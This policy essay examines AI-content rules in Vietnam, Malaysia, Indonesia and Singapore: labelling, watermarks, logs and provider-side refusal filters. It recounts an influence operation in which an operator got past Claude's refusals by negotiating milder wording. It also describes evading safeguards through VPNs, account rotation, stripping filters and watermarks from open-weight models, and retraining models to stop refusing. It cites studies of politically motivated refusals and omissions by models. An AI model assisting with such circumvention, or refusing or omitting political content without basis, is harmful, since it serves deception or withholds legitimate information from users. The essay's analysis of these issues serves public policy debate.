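Vietnam requires labels to appear before or when people see the content, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content* (2026). They can be on the content itself, in a caption or on the platform's interface, and creative works can carry them in the end credits. The end-credits option is sensible for films, but it offers little protection for the joke about the lost bank key, because anyone who cuts off the ending also removes the label. If several companies work on a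 clip, whoever releases it to the public must label it, using information from the others. Malaysia's code puts the labelling duty on platforms instead.

Spelling correction, translation and technical edits that leave the meaning unchanged don't need a label. Without these exemptions, almost every phone photo and edited article would need one, and people would soon stop noticing the labels.

The law prohibits developing, deploying or using AI to spread false content that seriously threatens national security or public order. It also prohibits hiding or falsifying required labels. The false-content rule is narrower than the cybersecurity law's AI clause because it requires both falsehood and a serious threat. But it does not protect satirists, because the police can still use the cybersecurity law.

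After a serious incident, the authorities can require a provider to suspend, withdraw or reassess its system. They can also stop an older system during its grace period if they consider the risk serious. Because suspension can have the same effect as blocking the service, an order to disable one feature, such as generating fake statements by real people, would usually be more proportionate, as with Grok.

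Vietnamese authorities can demand technical documentation, operating logs and training data during an inspection. But a provider describing its system's level of risk in advance generally does not have to hand over raw training data, model parameters or source code, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Logs may reveal more about critics than the other materials, because they can show what a person asked the model to make.

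#### How much of it works so far

Vietnam's government released its AI implementation decree on 7 May, six days after it officially took effect, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). Earlier drafts had set stricter deadlines for reporting incidents. Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must notify the science ministry through an online portal before launch, but by 5 June the ministry had neither opened the portal nor announced another way to file.

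Systems that were already running on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. If a new version counts as a new system, the grace period may soon cover few of the popular video models, because they are replaced so often.

The Vietnamese prime minister's Decision 33, in force since 15 August, lists 46 high-risk systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster counts 31 in transport, seven in ethnicity and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation. Media and content generation is not a category, so a general video generator is probably medium-risk. That level covers systems that may mislead people who do not realise they are seeing AI-generated content. The provider must explain on request how the system works and what safeguards it has. A foreign provider would not need a local representative under the AI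 law, but the cybersecurity law can force it to open an office after repeated refusals.

News organisations have had additional duties since 1 July under Decree 237, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July* (2026). They must label AI-made content that could mislead, keep activity logs and give AI-generated content to inspectors on request. The decree also bans using AI to produce material that "could harm" national security, public order or anyone's lawful interests, whether or not the material is false. A newspaper that uses AI to analyse leaked accounts could therefore break the rule even if its story is accurate. Its logs could also put the source at risk if they contain the leaked material.

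### Bills and guidelines in the other three countries

Malaysia's planned AI Governance Bill would cover model providers. A consultation paper of 10 July 2026 defines a developer as anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, how well it performs or "what limits are built into it". That includes companies that adapt someone else's model. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), the bill would apply to systems on the Malaysian market and to any system used by a deployer established in Malaysia, wherever the servers are. Personal use would be exempt, so existing laws would still mostly govern individuals who use AI for personal purposes.

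The proposal has three risk levels. It would ban systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. Systems that create a risk of harm without such intent would be subject to stricter duties, and those responsible for the rest would only have to give "due regard" to general principles. Harm means death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty or "contravention of any written law".

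The last of these makes the high-risk category hard to limit. Section 233 is a written law, and people can use any good image generator or chatbot to break it. The authority would also consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, which might keep ordinary office software out. But a provider could not tell from the proposal whether the risk of users insulting someone would make its chatbot high-risk. Parliament could fix this by listing the serious offences that count.

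According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the new AI authority could issue directions to reduce risk after an incident, which would include misuse and near misses that could cause harm. If the authority asked a provider to stop its model from depicting ministers, the direction would affect every future clip, including satire, rather than one existing post. The bill should at least specify who can appeal against such a direction.

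The Malaysian government has repeatedly delayed its AI governance bill. In November 2025 The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025) reported that it was close. In July 2026 Rahmat Lim & Partners still expected the government to table it that year, but in October The Star's *Gobind* (2026) gave early 2027 as the new date. On 24 November the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told Parliament that the bill would introduce measures including incident reports, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). His ministry also wants developers of children's chatbots to build in filters against harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026), but neither the bill nor the call for filters binds providers yet.

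Indonesia's government drafted two presidential regulations in 2025, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, but it is unclear whether the president has signed them. For now, the ministry's main powers over providers come from the registration duty and the rule against "facilitating" prohibited content. As the Grok case showed, the ministry can use these rules to block a service, but they do not specify in advance which safeguards are sufficient.

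Singapore uses criminal law for explicit images and voluntary guidance for chatbots. Since 17 August 2026, producing an intimate image of someone without consent has been an offence, even if AI generates the image from scratch. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025* (2026). Previously, the definition covered only images made by altering an existing picture or recording.

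The offence targets the person who uses the tool. Singapore Law Watch's *When a deepfake image becomes real harm* describes it as intentionally producing such material, and gives the example of someone who turns a classmate's social media photo into a nude. The ministry's *First Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* explains that the existing offences of possessing or accessing such images already covered people who made them, so the new offence mainly adds clarity.

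The offence probably does not cover the maker of a general image model, who does not intend any particular nude. A second new offence covers people who set up or manage online locations to circulate obscene material to ten or more people. It could cover the administrator of a Telegram channel that shares fake nudes, but probably not an app that returns each picture only to the customer who ordered it. Prosecutors could try using the general offence of abetment against an app built to undress people. A specific offence of supplying such a tool would be clearer and would not cover general image models.

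The *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, which Singapore's regulator IMDA published in July 2026, are voluntary. They ask deployers to publish an "info card" that explains what the chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, how it handles data and how users can report problems. They also ask model providers to give deployers information about the underlying model. A company such as OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT directly to the public, is a deployer too.

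MDDI calls the guidelines a voluntary baseline and says it will consider the type of harm and how well existing measures work when it deals with specific risks. The guidelines do not require chatbots to refuse anything, so they carry little risk of overreach. They also would not have stopped the bank clip.

### Filters, marks and logs

A provider can stop a clip by training the model to refuse certain requests, checking the prompt with a separate filter, or checking the finished video before the user receives it. Each can miss something. The man could describe the finance minister's face without naming him, or upload a photograph. A check on the finished video might recognise the face, but only if the provider keeps a list of faces to protect. Such a list would probably start with senior politicians, who are also the most common subjects of satire.

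Providers can also refuse a request in one country and allow it in others. They usually infer the user's country from an internet address, a phone number or payment details. Users can get around this with a VPN and a foreign phone number. The check can also fail when someone uses the model through another company's app, because the provider may see only the location of that company's server. The language of a request is a poor guide to the user's country because people in several countries speak Malay.

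The two main kinds of mark are provenance data and invisible watermarks. Provenance data is a signed record, attached to the file, of which tool made it and how it was edited. It is easy to check but also easy to lose, because many platforms strip it when they re-encode an upload, and a screen recording doesn't capture it. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that the right detector can recognise. It often survives compression, but heavy editing or processing with another AI model can remove it. Decree 142 accepts metadata, digital signatures or other provenance measures, so a provider may be able to comply with provenance data alone, even though it is easier to lose than a watermark.

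The absence of a mark is only weak evidence that a clip is genuine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clips of ministers are fake, providers mark 60% of the fakes, and half of those marks survive sharing. Then 60 fakes still carry a mark, and the other 140 are among the 940 unmarked clips. An unmarked clip has about a 15% chance of being fake, compared with 20% for a clip chosen at random. A platform that treated unmarked clips as genuine would miss 70% of the fakes.

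Open-weight models are the hardest case for these rules because the user controls the software. He can usually remove the filters around the model and the step that marks its output as AI-generated. He can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A rule against removing marks lets prosecutors charge him if they find him, but marks are most useful when nobody knows who made the clip.

If someone uses an online AI service to make a fraudulent clip, the provider's logs can help investigators find them. A provider that keeps prompts and outputs could confirm that its model made the clip and identify the account that requested it. But logs also include drafts, abandoned jokes and questions that people never meant to publish. Vietnam's cybersecurity law prohibits using AI to create banned content, not just posting it, so a log could become evidence against someone who showed the result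 to nobody. Requiring a court order for access to logs would protect users without preventing fraud investigations.

### Anthropic and the fake accounts aimed at Malaysia

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed an influence operation that mainly targeted Malaysia. Someone used Claude to build and run a commercial platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The platform combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

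The fake accounts behaved like ordinary users at first so that X would be less likely to detect them. Malaysia Pulse had AI rewrite genuine Malaysian reporting several times and published it under invented bylines. The operators also used Claude to work on dossiers with fabricated allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic did not identify who paid for the operation, and the request for views is not evidence that the prime minister knew about it.

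Claude refused some requests, fully or in part, including after identifying one dossier as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building. Judging requests one at a time can miss this kind of abuse, because a dashboard for managing social media accounts looks harmless until someone connects it to 1,000 fake accounts. Anthropic found the account through its own detection systems, removed it and published the site names and other traces of the network.

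This operation would have been hard to stop with takedown orders. Many of the posts may have been ordinary opinions or rewritten news, which are not unlawful in themselves. The deception was in who seemed to be posting them. A government would also have been poorly placed to police a network that sought to help its own leader. Anthropic found that the operator had pursued a contract with MCMC, the regulator that sends removal requests, but found no evidence that the operator got one.

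MCMC denied involvement and said it was reviewing the report. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reports that the Istanbul company Anthropic linked to the platform also denied involvement. Neow Choo Seong, a youth official of the Malaysian Chinese Association, a political party, asked why a private company had found the operation before the authorities did. Part of the reason is that Anthropic could see the prompts, while outsiders could see only the posts.

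The ban probably had a modest effect. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities, so there may have been little influence to prevent. The ban also left in place the software Claude had already written and the fake X accounts, which only X could close.

Determined operators can also return after a ban. In another case in the report, one person in Bangladesh rotated among 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Claude does not generate images, so he probably took its image prompts to other companies' models. Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, which Anthropic blocks in Iran. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has also seen people move to open-source models when its safeguards got in their way. Bans are therefore more likely to make an operation harder than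 to end it.

OpenAI has taken similar action in the region. *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) reports that it banned a small network of ChatGPT accounts of Chinese origin that wrote posts about Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in the South China Sea. Neither company needed a government order, which makes their action quicker and less dependent on the interests of those in power, but the public has to trust the companies' account of what they found. Independent researchers could check more of it if providers gave them access to samples of the evidence, with the names of uninvolved people removed.

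### When a filter replaces an order

A filter blocks content before anyone publishes it, so there is no post for others to defend and no order for a court to review. The user sees a refusal, which may not mention a government even if a ministry asked for the restriction. The appeal routes in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia apply to directions, instructions or blocks, so a person whom a filter stopped from making a parody has nothing to appeal.

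Takedown totals also leave out the requests that AI models refuse, which can be numerous. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests to make images of the candidates and other leading politicians in the month before the 2024 US presidential election. Some of these images would have been deceptive fakes and others cartoons or birthday jokes, but the total doesn't distinguish between them, and neither could a filter that only looked for politicians' names.

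*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that models from DeepSeek and Baidu refused about a third of 145 questions about Chinese politics, compared with less than 3% for models from OpenAI and Meta. The questions were asked in Chinese and English, and the gap remained in English. China's strict rules on political content probably explain much of the difference, though training data may also contribute.

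Noels, Bied, Buyl and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official languages of the United Nations. They asked about political figures and looked for refusals and for answers that left out important facts. They found some of both across all the models, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. An omission is harder to notice than a refusal, because the user still gets a fluent answer.

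Neither study tested Malay, Indonesian or Vietnamese, or measured the effect of a demand from any of the four governments. They show that models can systematically refuse political questions, but not that Southeast Asian law causes these refusals. Researchers could test for this by asking the same questions about local politicians from inside and outside each country, and repeating the test after a new rule takes effect. Including favourable questions as well as critical ones would help distinguish a model that avoids all politics from one that protects the government.

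Open-weight models can carry such refusals abroad. If a company in Jakarta builds a chatbot on a Chinese open-weight model, the chatbot may also refuse to discuss certain topics, even though no Indonesian official asked for this. The company can retrain the model to remove the refusals, but only if it notices them.

The case for putting duties on providers is still substantial. If users repost the bank clip 400 times, platforms have to find and judge 400 copies, often within hours and under threat of a fine. If the provider refuses to generate the clip, it makes one decision, and platforms have no copies to wrongly remove. A refusal may also restrict the speaker less than a takedown. The man loses a realistic forgery but keeps his account and his other posts, and he can still write that the bank is badly run, draw the minister as a cartoon or film an actor.

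This is more convincing when the provider can recognise the harm from the request. When someone uploads a stranger's photo and asks for a nude, the risk is clear before the image exists, and a refusal would block few legitimate uses. The same is true of a request for a fake login page that copies a bank's. But a request to depict a minister announcing a bank closure could come from a fraudster, a comedian, a film student or the bank's own crisis team. The provider knows less about the purpose of the content than a platform that can read the caption and comments.

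Binding duties to refuse are easiest to justify for sexual images of real people, child abuse material and obvious fraud tools. For political content, requiring a mark and a visible label is usually less intrusive than requiring refusal, even though some marks and labels will be lost. A government that asks a provider to restrict a political topic should have to put the request in writing and publish it, and the provider should tell users why it refused them. Singapore's info card would be a practical place to list such restrictions, because chatbot deployers are already asked to explain there what their products will not do.
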